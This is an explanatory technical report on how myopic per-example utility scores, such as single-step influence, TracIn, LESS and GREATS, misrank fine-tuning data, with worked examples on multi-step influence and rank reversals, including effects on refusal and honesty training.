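# Myopic per-example utility scores and what they miss in alignment fine-tuning

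## What does it mean to score a training example, and when is the score myopic?

Data selection means choosing, from a larger pool of candidates, the examples used to train a machine-learning model. Many selection methods give each candidate a utility score, a number that estimates how much training on that candidate would help, and the developer keeps the candidates with the highest scores. A score is myopic if it leaves out effects that arise later in training, in combination with other examples, or in behaviour that the developer's evaluation examples don't test. These omissions matter particularly for safety, because developers use fine-tuning to teach a language model to refuse some requests and to admit what it does not know. The model may not learn these behaviours if the selection method discards the examples that teach them.

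### Fine-tuning, and why developers select data for it

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account of how engineers trained the Apertus models, describes the purpose of fine-tuning as aligning a model's behaviour, safety and preferences with the project's goals. In supervised fine-tuning, each example z pairs a prompt x with a response y that the developer wants the model to give.

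The loss measures how badly the model predicts that response. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

ℓ(z;θ) = −(1/|y|) Σₜ log P_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which may number in the billions. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, and one that gives every correct token a probability of nine tenths has a loss of about 0.11. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the prompt supplies context but adds nothing to the loss, which is computed only on the response.

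The gradient ∇ℓ(z;θ) is a list with one entry per parameter, each entry giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. A training step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(z;θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The guide's sample configuration for fine-tuning uses 0.00002. Real training averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and the usual optimizer, Adam, rescales it before stepping, but this simpler form is enough to show where scores come from.

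Cost is one reason to train on a selection of the available data instead of all of it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) adds better performance, keeping test questions out of the training data, and reducing unwanted behaviour such as bias and toxicity. Training on more data can also give worse results. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web search, compared training runs and found that discarding about half of the raw fine-tuning candidates gave better aggregate results than training on all of them, although individual benchmarks did not all move in the same direction. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that a well-chosen 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples often gave better results than the whole pool.

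Albalak and colleagues split every selection method into two parts: a utility function, which maps each example to a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses those numbers to choose the dataset. The utility function can be very crude. One of their examples returns 1 if a text has more than ten tokens and 0 otherwise. The most common mechanism in this report is top-k selection, which scores every example separately and keeps the k highest-scoring ones, where k is the selection budget.

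More ambitious scores define "help" using a target set, a collection of held-out examples of the wanted behaviour. A training example helps to the extent that training on it lowers L_target(θ), the average loss on the target set. Target sets can be tiny. Xia and colleagues used nine examples, one per language, for a multilingual question-answering test.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal selection as the subset of the pool, within the budget, that gives the trained model the lowest loss on the target task, with a small target set standing in for the task. Nobody can search for this subset directly, because even a pool of 100 examples and a budget of 10 allow about 17 trillion subsets, each needing its own training run. Utility scores are a shortcut around that search, and every kind of myopia discussed below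 results from the shortcut.

### Single-step influence

The simplest principled score estimates how far the target loss would fall after one training step on the example. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, gave the derivation on which later work builds. It takes two lines. For a small change in the parameters, a first-order (straight-line) approximation gives

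L_target(θ′) ≈ L_target(θ) + ∇L_target(θ) · (θ′ − θ)

and substituting the training step for θ′ − θ gives

L_target(θ) − L_target(θ′) ≈ η ∇L_target(θ) · ∇ℓ(z;θ)

The right-hand side is the single-step influence of z. The dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and sums the results, so the score is positive when the gradients for the example and the target set point in broadly the same direction, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The approximation ignores terms that grow with η².

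A two-parameter model illustrates the arithmetic. Its target loss is θ₁² + ½θ₂², and its current parameters are θ = (1, 1), so the target gradient is (2, 1). Three candidate examples have the gradients below.

| Example | Gradient | Dot product with (2, 1) | Score at η = 0.1 | Actual fall at η = 0.1 | Score at η = 0.01 | Actual fall at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 4 | 0.40 | 0.370 | 0.040 | 0.0397 |
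| B | (4, −3) | 5 | 0.50 | 0.295 | 0.050 | 0.0480 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.10 | −0.115 | −0.010 | −0.0102 |

Example C raises the target loss, as its negative score predicts. B's gradient is less aligned with the target gradient than A's, but it is more than twice as long, and the dot product grows with length, so B scores higher than A at both learning rates. B is in fact better at the smaller learning rate, but at the larger one its long step overshoots and A lowers the target loss more.

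That last error is ordinary inaccuracy, since the score mispredicts the step it describes. It is usually modest when steps are small. Pruthi and colleagues tested the approximation on a 240,000-parameter network that reads handwritten digits. For 100 test images, they compared the estimated change in loss with the actual change at each update and found a correlation of 0.978. Language models are far larger and differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the more serious problem is that a score can predict the next step almost perfectly and still be a bad guide to which examples a developer should keep.

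### Three kinds of short-sightedness

One cause of myopia is the score's horizon, the number of training steps between using an example and measuring its effect. Single-step influence has a horizon of one. *LEAD* (2025), a paper on selecting data in rounds, defines utility as an example's expected contribution to the model's future improvement, a definition most developers would accept. A score computed from the current gradients covers only the earliest part of that improvement.

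In a hypothetical case, the target set pairs dangerous requests with reasoned refusals, and harmless requests that sound dangerous with helpful answers. One candidate training example is a two-sentence refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. Another answers one question about household bleach, declines a second, and explains why it treats them differently. After one training step, the short refusal lowers the target loss more, because it raises the probability of the stock phrases that open most refusals. If training then runs for 500 more steps on the rest of the data, which is full of those phrases, the model would have learned them without the short refusal, so that example's advantage disappears. The bleach example still lowers the loss because it helped the model distinguish the two kinds of question. Multi-step influence is an example's estimated effect on target loss after a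 stated number of further steps, and a rank reversal is a change in which example is better as that number changes.

Scoring examples over a longer horizon does not account for interactions between them. Top-k selection treats the value of a set as the sum of the values of its members. *TAROT* (Feng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that this assumption fails even in simple linear regression. Suppose a pool of honesty examples contains forty paraphrases of one exchange, in which the assistant admits that it cannot see the user's calendar, and a single exchange in which it admits an arithmetic mistake. If each paraphrase scores slightly higher, top-k selection with a budget of forty takes all the paraphrases and drops the only example about admitting errors, although the model probably has little left to learn from the paraphrases by the fifth one. *Query-based Submodular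 Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) makes the general point that each redundant pick does more harm as the budget shrinks. Examples can also reinforce one another. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) cites earlier studies in which a group of related examples often has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects.

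The target set may also leave out the behaviour that matters. This is the hardest of the three problems to notice, because the score can be accurate for everything it measures. In a hypothetical refusal case, a developer who wants a better programming assistant builds a target set of coding questions. One candidate training example pairs a request for a program that secretly copies a partner's messages with working, well-commented code. Training on it lowers the loss on the coding questions, so it scores well, but no question in the target set would show that the model had also become slightly more willing to help with stalking.

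Real fine-tuning data can change safety behaviour even when it is far less extreme than that. *DataShield* (2026) reports that training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, severely degraded the safety of a Qwen2.5 model but had no obvious effect on a Llama 3 model. A target set made only of ordinary tasks would not reveal the damage or the difference between the models. Loss is also an imperfect measure of the behaviour that a target set does cover. Nayak and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the 500-example subsets that different methods placed closest to the target set. In four of five tasks, one method left a much higher target loss than another but gave better task performance.

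Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026) draw the boundary differently in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They use "myopic selection" for a policy that maximises immediate gain at the expense of later learning, skills the model already had, or robustness on unfamiliar inputs. Their setting is a model fine-tuned in stages, say on mathematics and then on safety data. They argue that two updates can make equal progress on the current stage but affect the next one differently, because equal progress fixes only how far each update moves along the current target gradient. In the two-parameter model, examples with gradients (2, 0) and (0, 4) both have a dot product of 4 with the current target. If the next stage's loss has the gradient (1, −1) at the same point, the products become 2 and −4, so the first example helps the next stage and the second harms it. The target set is partly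 at fault here, since a few held-out questions from the next stage would have exposed the difference at the first step.

### What counts as misranking, and how anyone could tell

A score misranks two examples when it places one above the other but actual training gives the reverse order. Only order matters, so a score that overstates every effect tenfold misranks nothing. Under top-k selection, a misranked pair does harm only if one example falls inside the budget and the other outside it. Researchers usually summarise agreement across many pairs with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to whole selection methods, defining a "myopia gap" as the average distance between a method's rank on immediate performance and its rank on long-run performance.

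"Actual training" needs pinning down, because the answer depends on how long training lasts, which other examples are present and what the developer measures at the end. The usual yardstick is the leave-one-out effect. Train a model on the full dataset D, train another on D without the example z, and compare:

LOO(z) = L_target(θ without z) − L_target(θ with z)

A positive value means that removing z made the target loss worse, so z was helping. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the idea to statistics in the early 1980s. It is appealing because it is a direct experiment that a lay reader can follow, and it doesn't need the assumptions about the shape of the loss that gradient-based estimates rely on. Its horizon is the whole training run, so it can reveal when another score's horizon is too short.

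Computing leave-one-out effects for n examples requires training n + 1 models, which would mean some 270,000 fine-tuning runs for the pool that Xia and colleagues used. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training twice on identical data generally gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the batches are random. One example among thousands changes the result very little, so its effect is hard to distinguish from this random variation without even more runs. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating every effect to within a standard deviation σ takes a number of runs proportional to at least n/σ², so halving the error quadruples the number of runs.

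Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran this kind of retraining experiment on a small scale. They used GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and 1,024 text sequences, from which they picked 50 at random for removal. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models with one sequence missing, keeping the starting parameters and batch order the same within a seed. Measuring the effects of 50 examples therefore took 2,550 training runs. Two gradient-based influence estimates, both more elaborate than single-step influence, agreed with the measured ranking at average Spearman correlations of 0.36 and 0.40. This is well above chance but far from a reliable ranking, though some of the shortfall may be noise that remained after averaging.

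Because retraining takes so much compute, researchers now more often remove many examples at once. They retrain on many random subsets of the data and check whether the summed scores of the examples in each subset predict how the retrained model behaves. This test is also noisy. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured the ratio of the variance from random training to the variance from the choice of subset. It was 0.19 and 0.39 in two language tasks and 3.43 in an image task. By the paper's formula, at a ratio of 3.43 even a perfect score would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with one retraining per subset, and 0.77 with five. A low correlation can therefore come from too few retrainings as well as from a bad score.

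Leave-one-out effects have limitations besides the computation they require. Pruthi and colleagues note that deleting one of several near-copies is likely to change nothing, even if the copies together matter a great deal. Each of the forty calendar paraphrases would have an effect close to zero, and a developer who removed every example with a near-zero effect would lose the lesson entirely. Leave-one-out effects also depend on the target set. If the developer of the programming assistant retrained without the message-copying example and measured loss on the coding questions, the loss would rise, which would confirm the example's high score.

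## How are single-step scores computed in practice?

Methods for computing single-step scores differ mainly in how they handle three practical problems with the formula. Both gradients in the formula change as the parameters move, so practitioners must choose when in training to compute them. Full gradients for every candidate in a large pool take a lot of compute and storage. The formula also assumes plain gradient steps, not Adam's. Many of the methods build on a method published in 2020.

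### Adding up steps over a training run

Pruthi and colleagues derived single-step influence as part of a method called TracIn, which works like bookkeeping. Suppose each training step uses one example. The step changes the target loss a little, and TracIn credits that change to the example. An example that comes up five times collects five credits, and the credits of all examples add up exactly to the total fall in target loss over the run. Replacing each measured change with its first-order estimate gives

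TracIn(z) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L_target(θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z;θₜ)

where the sum runs over the steps that used z. When a step uses a batch of b examples, each gets a 1/b share.

This version needs the parameters from every step, which developers don't normally store. The practical version, TracInCP, computes the same sum over a few checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers already save during training. It assumes the model trained on z once at each checkpoint. Pruthi and colleagues advise choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because gradients after convergence are tiny and add almost nothing to the sum.

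The TracIn paper mainly tested the method on finding mislabelled images, but TracInCP, the checkpoint version, can also score examples that the model never trained on, which data selection requires. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that TracInCP gives identical examples identical scores, whereas the full version's scores depend on when each copy came up in training. TracInCP therefore gives a steadier estimate of an example's average influence, but identical scores are a drawback for selection because the fortieth copy of an example scores as high as the first.

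### Following an example's effect forward

Each term in a TracIn score measures an immediate effect at one checkpoint, so even a score built from ten checkpoints across the whole run leaves out later effects. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* with a change to the training loss at a single step. TracIn's sum then has one non-zero term, for that step, even though the altered parameters affect every gradient computed afterwards.

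The missing part can be worked out. Suppose training on z displaces the parameters by a small amount d. At the next step the model computes its gradient from the displaced point, so the gradient differs by about Hd. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the batch's gradient changes as the parameters move. After that step the displacement is (I − ηH)d, where I is the identity matrix, and every later step multiplies it again. If the model used z at step s and training ends at step T, the multi-step influence is

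η_s ∇L_target(θ_T) · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇ℓ(z;θ_s)

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) build on this formula in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* and trace it to work from 2019. Unlike the formula, a TracIn term uses the target gradient at the moment of the step instead of at the end of training, and it leaves out the whole product.

The product can matter a great deal. Suppose two examples have equal TracIn scores. The first moves the model in a direction that later batches also train, where the learning rate times the curvature is 0.1. Each later step keeps 90% of the displacement, so 12% is left after 20 steps. The second moves the model in a direction where later batches have no curvature, so all of its displacement remains. Their lasting effects differ by a factor of about eight. Adding more checkpoints would not reveal this, because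 each one only adds another immediate effect. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, add that even methods that keep the product usually derive it for plain gradient steps. Their AdamW-influence corrects this mismatch with AdamW training.

Classical influence functions, which come from statistics, take a different route. They ask where the minimum of the training loss would move if z had slightly more weight:

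IF(z) = ∇L_target(θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z;θ̂)

Here θ̂ is the fully trained model, H is the Hessian of the whole training loss, and the sign gives helpful examples positive scores. The inverse Hessian is closely related to the product above. If the Hessian never changed and z took part in every step, the surviving displacements in a direction with curvature h would add up to η(1 + (1−ηh) + (1−ηh)² + …), which equals 1/h. A classical influence function therefore accounts for effects over many later steps, but only for a model that has converged to a minimum, and it ignores the order of the data.

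Fine-tuning usually stops after a few epochs (passes through the data), well before any such point. Schioppa and colleagues also note that retraining is not guaranteed to reach the shifted minimum, even if it exists. H is also very large, with about 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Every version for language models therefore approximates the inverse. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this in *ZOIF* without computing gradients directly, because computing them for a 13-billion-parameter model can take over twelve times the memory of running it. They make small random changes to the parameters and estimate the target gradient from the changes in loss. They then search for the parameter change that corresponds to H⁻¹ times that gradient, move the model slightly in that direction and record how each candidate's loss changes. To save compute, they skip the preliminary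 training that would bring the model near a minimum, and accept that the result is only a local approximation of the classical quantity.

### Scoring a whole pool before training

Using TracIn to choose training data is circular, because the selection needs checkpoints that should themselves come from a run on the selected data. Xia and colleagues avoid this in LESS with a warm-up run, in which they fine-tune on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and save a checkpoint after each. When they took gradients from the original model instead, the average over three benchmarks fell from 49.3 to 46.2, about the same as random selection. That variant also could not use LESS's correction for Adam, so the missing warm-up may not explain the whole drop.

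The rest of LESS makes the gradients smaller and adjusts them for Adam, the optimizer used in fine-tuning. The warm-up trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to a model whose original weights stay frozen, which shrinks the gradient to under 2% of its full size for Llama 2 7B. Adam rescales the gradient by keeping running averages of past gradients and of their squares, then dividing the first by the square root of the second, entry by entry. LESS therefore replaces each candidate's gradient with Γ(z), the step Adam would take on it given the averages from the warm-up. It then multiplies Γ(z) and the target gradient by the same random matrix of plus and minus ones, which reduces each to 8,192 numbers and roughly preserves their dot product.

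The final score sums similarities over the four checkpoints:

LESS(z) = Σᵢ η̄ᵢ cos(∇L_target(θᵢ), Γ(z;θᵢ))

where η̄ᵢ is the average learning rate in epoch i. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. Xia and colleagues use it because the loss averages over tokens, which gives long responses shorter gradients, so a plain dot product fills the selection with short responses. In the two-parameter model from the previous section, example B beat example A on the dot product, 5 to 4. On the cosine A wins, 0.80 to 0.45. The correction has a price, since a cosine no longer estimates how far the loss would fall.

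If the target set covers several subtasks, such as the 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test, LESS scores each candidate against every subtask's average gradient and keeps the highest score. It then selects the highest-scoring candidates, by default 5% of the pool. Computing the gradients for about 270,000 candidates took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The stored results take up 17.7 gigabytes, and choosing data for a new target set takes less than a minute. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that LESS also counts a duplicate at full value.

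Later versions keep most of this recipe. Wu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *ICONS*, apply it to models that handle images and text, but doubt that scores for different tasks are on the same scale. They instead give each candidate a vote for every task on which it scores in the top 20%, and select the candidates with the most votes. This favours examples that help with many tasks over those that matter for only one, which is questionable if that one task is refusing dangerous requests. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM FineTuning* reduces the computation needed by compressing the model into a smaller one, adjusting the smaller model so that its gradients resemble the original's, and using it to score the data.

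*Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) avoids computing per-example gradients. The dot product of two gradients is the same in either order, so if a step on z lowers the loss on the target set, a step on the target set should lower the loss on z by about the same amount. ToV therefore trains on the target set and checks which candidates' losses change. Testing 30,000 candidates directly would take 30,000 separate steps, plus a measurement of the target loss after each.

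In their experiments, the pool holds 36,864 examples. They train a base model on a random 4,096 of these for four epochs. After each epoch, they copy the model, train the copy for one epoch on 1,024 target examples at a tenth of the learning rate, and compare the two models' losses on every remaining candidate. A candidate's score is the average difference in loss over the four epochs. Short examples have noisier scores and would otherwise dominate the top of the ranking, so the method sorts candidates into ten groups by length and takes the same number from each. The main version fills half the budget with the highest scorers and the rest with random examples for variety.

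Train on Validation uses a batch size of 16, so one epoch on the target set is 64 updates, and the method isn't strictly single-step. But these updates are all on the target set, so the method doesn't measure how a candidate's effect changes when the model goes on to train on other data, as a longer-horizon score would need to. One of its three scoring rules uses the size of each token's change but not its direction. Under that rule, a candidate can score highly because training on the target set made it harder to predict, although by the symmetry argument such a candidate should hurt.

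In *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues skip even the training on the target set. They put a few target examples in the model's prompt and use the model's behaviour with that prompt to estimate the target loss after training on a candidate. The scores become weights that change as training proceeds, so the method doesn't have to discard any data. It also works for DPO and SimPO, which train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

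### Scoring inside each batch

A score that a developer computes before training goes out of date as training changes the model. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* also objects that changing the model or task means running the whole pipeline again. Online selection avoids both problems by drawing a large candidate batch at every training step, scoring it with the current model and updating on only part of it.

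In GREATS, the method of Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *GREATS: Online Selection of High-Quality Data for LLM Training in Every Iteration*, the starting score is single-step influence, and the selection is greedy. After picking an example z*, the method lowers the score of every remaining candidate z by

η² ∇ℓ(z) · H ∇ℓ(z*)

where H is now the Hessian of the target loss. The penalty is large when z would push the model the same way as z*. Suppose the candidate batch contains A and two copies of B from the two-parameter model, with a learning rate of 0.1. B scores 0.50 and A scores 0.40, so top-k selection with a budget of two would take both copies of B. GREATS takes one B and then recalculates. The second copy drops to 0.09 and A to 0.38, so A gets the other place. This is the better choice: after one step on B, adding A lowers the target loss by a further 0.35, while adding the second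 B raises it by 0.115.

Computing H for a language model takes too much computation, so GREATS replaces it with the identity matrix. In the example, this changes the recalculated scores to 0.25 and 0.42 and leaves A ahead. A further shortcut avoids building each example's gradient. In a simple linear layer, an example's gradient is the product of the layer's input and the error signal at its output. The dot product of two examples' gradients is therefore the dot product of their inputs times the dot product of their error signals. Training already computes the inputs and error signals, so GREATS adds the target examples to the batch and gets all the scores from one backward pass. In a test on a small GPT model, training handled 71.3 examples per second with GREATS, compared with 76.2 without it and 4.2 with a direct implementation. The shortcut assumes plain gradient steps even when the model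 trains with Adam.

GREATS corrects for redundancy only within a batch. If the forty calendar paraphrases from the previous section arrive in forty different batches, the last is not penalised for resembling the first, although its gradient has probably shrunk because the model has already learned from the others. GREATS recomputes the score at every step, but each score still estimates the effect of only one step.

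Two methods from 2026 account for the Adam optimizer in their scores. One of them, *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), selects data for pre-training, the stage before fine-tuning. It scores each candidate by the update Adam would make, treating Adam's running averages as temporarily fixed. Its target set is documents from the training corpus that resemble benchmark questions. OPUS penalises redundancy within a step and samples examples at random, favouring higher scores, because always taking the top ones can produce a narrow selection. The method adds 4.7% to compute.

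*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents LOOM, a method that needs no target set. LOOM compares each of 128 candidates with the average gradient of the other 127, using Adam's scaling, and greedily builds a weighted selection of up to 64. It leaves out the candidate's own gradient because every gradient agrees perfectly with itself, and this effect is largest for noisy or mislabelled examples. LOOM adds 5.4% to the time per step, but its target is whatever most of the data teaches. The gradient of a single reasoned refusal among 127 coding answers would probably agree with few of the others, so the refusal would score low even if the developer wanted the model to learn from it.

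### Measuring a real step

In *MATES*, Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) measure the effect of a training step directly instead of using the first-order approximation. They train the current model on one example for one step with the real optimizer, record the change in loss on the target set, and restore the model to its starting point. Their target set is LAMBADA, a language-modelling test, and the model is in pre-training. The measurement includes the effect of the curvature that made the dot product overrate B at the larger learning rate.

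Probing every document in a web corpus would be impractical, so the system probes only a small sample and trains BERT-base, a small language model, to predict the result from the text. BERT-base then scores the rest of the corpus. The system samples 20% of the data, favouring high scorers, trains the main model on it for 10,000 steps, then repeats the probing and updates the predictor. Selection took 21.7% of total compute for a model with 410 million parameters and 11.5% for one with a billion. For the smaller model, LESS multiplied total compute by almost 39 because it computed a gradient for every document.

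MATES takes a real training step, but only one, and it explicitly assumes that the influences of separate examples add up. Another weakness is that if a rare kind of document hardly appears in the probed sample, the BERT-base predictor has to estimate its value from documents that look similar.

### Loss and quality ratings

The scores that take the least compute don't estimate an example's effect on a target set. Some online methods keep the examples with the highest current loss or the largest gradient, on the theory that the model has most to learn from hard examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues object that corrupted data also has high loss, and that the model can't learn anything from it. A garbled answer may therefore score as high as an honest admission of a kind the model has never produced. *Utility-Diversity Aware Online Batch Selection for LLM Supervised Fine-tuning* (2025) criticises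 existing methods for relying on such scores alone, and adds a measure of diversity.

Other developers use a language model as a judge. *Efficient-Empathy* (2024) lists several such methods, including one that uses ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each example and another that groups the data and has GPT-4 choose from each group. A judge can recognise a well-reasoned refusal without computing gradients. But a rating based only on the text doesn't depend on whether the model being trained already refuses such requests reliably or has never refused anything. Forty good paraphrases of the same example also all get good ratings.

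| Method | Horizon | Interactions between examples | Target set | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn (checkpoint version) | One step, summed over checkpoints | Ignored | Any held-out examples | A gradient per candidate at each checkpoint |
| LESS | One Adam step, summed over four checkpoints | Ignored | A few examples per subtask | Warm-up run, plus 48 GPU-hours of gradients for 270,000 candidates |
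| Train on Validation | One step in theory; 64 updates on the target set in practice | Ignored by the score; random half adds variety | 1,024 examples in the experiments | Short training runs and two loss measurements per candidate in each epoch |
| GREATS | One step, rescored at every step | Penalty for similarity within the batch | At most 16 examples in the experiments | About 6% lower throughput |
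| OPUS | One optimizer step, rescored at every step | Penalty within the batch, plus random sampling | Corpus documents resembling benchmarks | 4.7% more compute |
| LOOM | One optimizer step, rescored at every step | Greedy, weighted choice within the batch | None; uses the other candidates | 5.4% more time per step |
| MATES | One real step, refreshed every 10,000 steps | Ignored | LAMBADA | 11.5% to 21.7% of total compute |
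| Classical influence functions | Training to convergence, in theory | Ignored | Any held-out examples | Approximating an inverse Hessian |
| Current loss or gradient length | None | Ignored | None | Loss is nearly free; gradient length costs more |
| Judge's rating | None | Usually ignored | None; uses the judge's criteria | One or more model calls per candidate |

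## Why can the best example for the next step be the wrong one for the whole run?

Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so an example's lasting benefit depends on the training that follows it. The benefit disappears if later data would soon have taught the model the same thing, but remains if later data teaches it slowly. A single-step score ignores this difference. The multi-step influence formula from the previous section, which Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) derived in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, accounts for it.

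### What later steps do to an example's effect

The formula compares two runs that are identical except that one skips example z at step s. With b examples in the batch, the influence of z on the target loss at the final step T is approximately

(η_s/b) ∇L_target(θ_T) · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇ℓ(z;θ_s)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓ(z;θ_s) gives the direction of the example's push when the model trains on it, and η_s/b gives its size. The brackets, one for each later step, together determine how much of the push is left at the end. The target gradient ∇L_target(θ_T) converts what is left into a change in the final target loss. If the model uses z in several epochs, Hara and colleagues sum one such term per use.

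Along a direction with curvature h, each bracket multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh, so the displacement fades where the loss curves upwards and lasts where it is flat. If the loss curves downwards, the displacement grows. If ηh is greater than 1, the displacement changes sign, which is one way an example's influence can reverse during training.

When the learning rate η times the curvature h is small, about e^(−ηhn) of the displacement remains after n steps. A single-step score therefore loses little if ηhn is well below 1 in every direction that matters and the target gradient has not changed much. At a learning rate of 0.00002, for example, 1,000 plain gradient steps would halve the displacement only where the curvature is about 35 or more. Adam rescales each parameter's step, so in real fine-tuning the threshold varies by parameter.

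Hara and colleagues compute the formula backwards from the end of training. They start with the final target gradient and multiply it by the last bracket, then by the one before, and so on. At each step, the dot product of the result with an example's gradient gives that example's influence, so a single backward pass covers every example in the run. They never build H, because the calculation needs only its product with a vector, but they need the parameters from every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reduces these to six checkpoints by dividing training into segments and treating the gradients and curvature as stable within each one.

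### Two examples that swap places

The brackets can reverse a ranking, as in a model with two parameters, a and b. Its loss is ½(10a² + 0.1b²), which curves a hundred times as sharply in a as in b. Training starts at a = 1 and b = 5, where the gradient is (10, 0.5). Training on example A lowers a by 0.1, and training on example B lowers b by 0.1. To first order, A reduces the loss by 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 and B reduces it by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so a single-step score ranks A far above B.

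Ordinary training on other data then continues with a learning rate of 0.05. Each step multiplies a by 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and b by 1 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.995. The head start from A shrinks by the same factor as a, and the head start from B by the same factor as b. The matching entries of the target gradient shrink by these factors too, so each step multiplies A's value by 0.5² = 0.25 and B's by 0.995² ≈ 0.990.

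| Further steps T | Value of A: 1.0 × 0.25^T | Value of B: 0.05 × 0.990^T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0500 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0495 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.0490 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0485 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.045 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.018 |

B overtakes A at the third step. The exact reductions in loss also cross at the third step. They start at 0.95 for A and 0.0495 for B and shrink at the same rates as the first-order estimates, so the approximation doesn't cause the reversal.

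Example A saves much less ordinary training than example B. One ordinary step takes a from 1 to 0.5, so A's reduction of 0.1 saves about 0.15 of a step. Ordinary steps lower b by only about 0.025 each, so B saves about four steps. A single-step score measures the fall in loss, which is large for A, but an example's value at the end of the run depends on how much progress it adds beyond what the other data would have made anyway.

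The reversal depends on when training stops. B's value halves about every 69 steps, and both examples would be worthless if the run continued to the minimum, but fine-tuning usually stops well before that. The reversal also depends on the target loss. If the target had its minimum somewhere else and its gradient stayed at (10, 0.5), A would lose only half its value per step, and B would overtake it at the fifth step instead. If the loss curved equally in a and b, later steps would shrink both head starts equally and the order would never change.

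In a language model, the steep directions are roughly those that later examples also train. In their work on temporal dependence, Wang and colleagues make this precise by approximating each batch's Hessian with the gradients of its examples. Under this approximation, each later example reduces the effect of z in proportion to how similar its gradient is to z's. In their example, an early text about quantum computing has little influence on the final model if many similar texts follow, and more if few do. Unlike in forgetting, the model still knows the material, but no longer because of the early text.

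The hypothetical short refusal from earlier is like A because the later data is full of the same stock phrases. The bleach example is like B if few later examples show the difference between dangerous questions and questions that only sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on handwritten digits and general text, so applying their result to refusals is an inference.

### How accurate the formula is

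The formula is exact for parameter changes on a quadratic loss with fixed curvature, and approximate otherwise. Hara and colleagues tested it on 200 training examples at a time from each of three datasets: income records, newsgroup posts and handwritten digits. They retrained without each example in turn and measured how far the final parameters moved along the target gradient. They ranked the examples by this measurement and by the formula's estimate, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

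For logistic regression, a simple model with a bowl-shaped loss, tau was between 0.93 and 0.95. For small neural networks, it was 0.75 on the income records and 0.45 on the other two datasets. A tau of 0.45 means that the formula puts nearly three-quarters of pairs in the right order. Classical influence functions did worse in all six comparisons. The theoretical guarantees are also weaker for neural networks, where the error bound can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

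Deng and colleagues tested the formula on the language model Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, the plain-gradient formula had a Spearman correlation of 0.33 with the measured effects of removing examples, and their version for AdamW reached 0.67. At 0.000006, the correlations fell to 0.16 and 0.28. Both learning rates are below the 0.00002 in the sample configuration quoted earlier. They explain that each step adds a small approximation error, which is larger at higher learning rates, and that these errors accumulate over the remaining steps. A longer horizon therefore reduces the error from ignoring later steps but adds approximation error, and only selection experiments can show which matters more.

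### Short-horizon bias in learning rates

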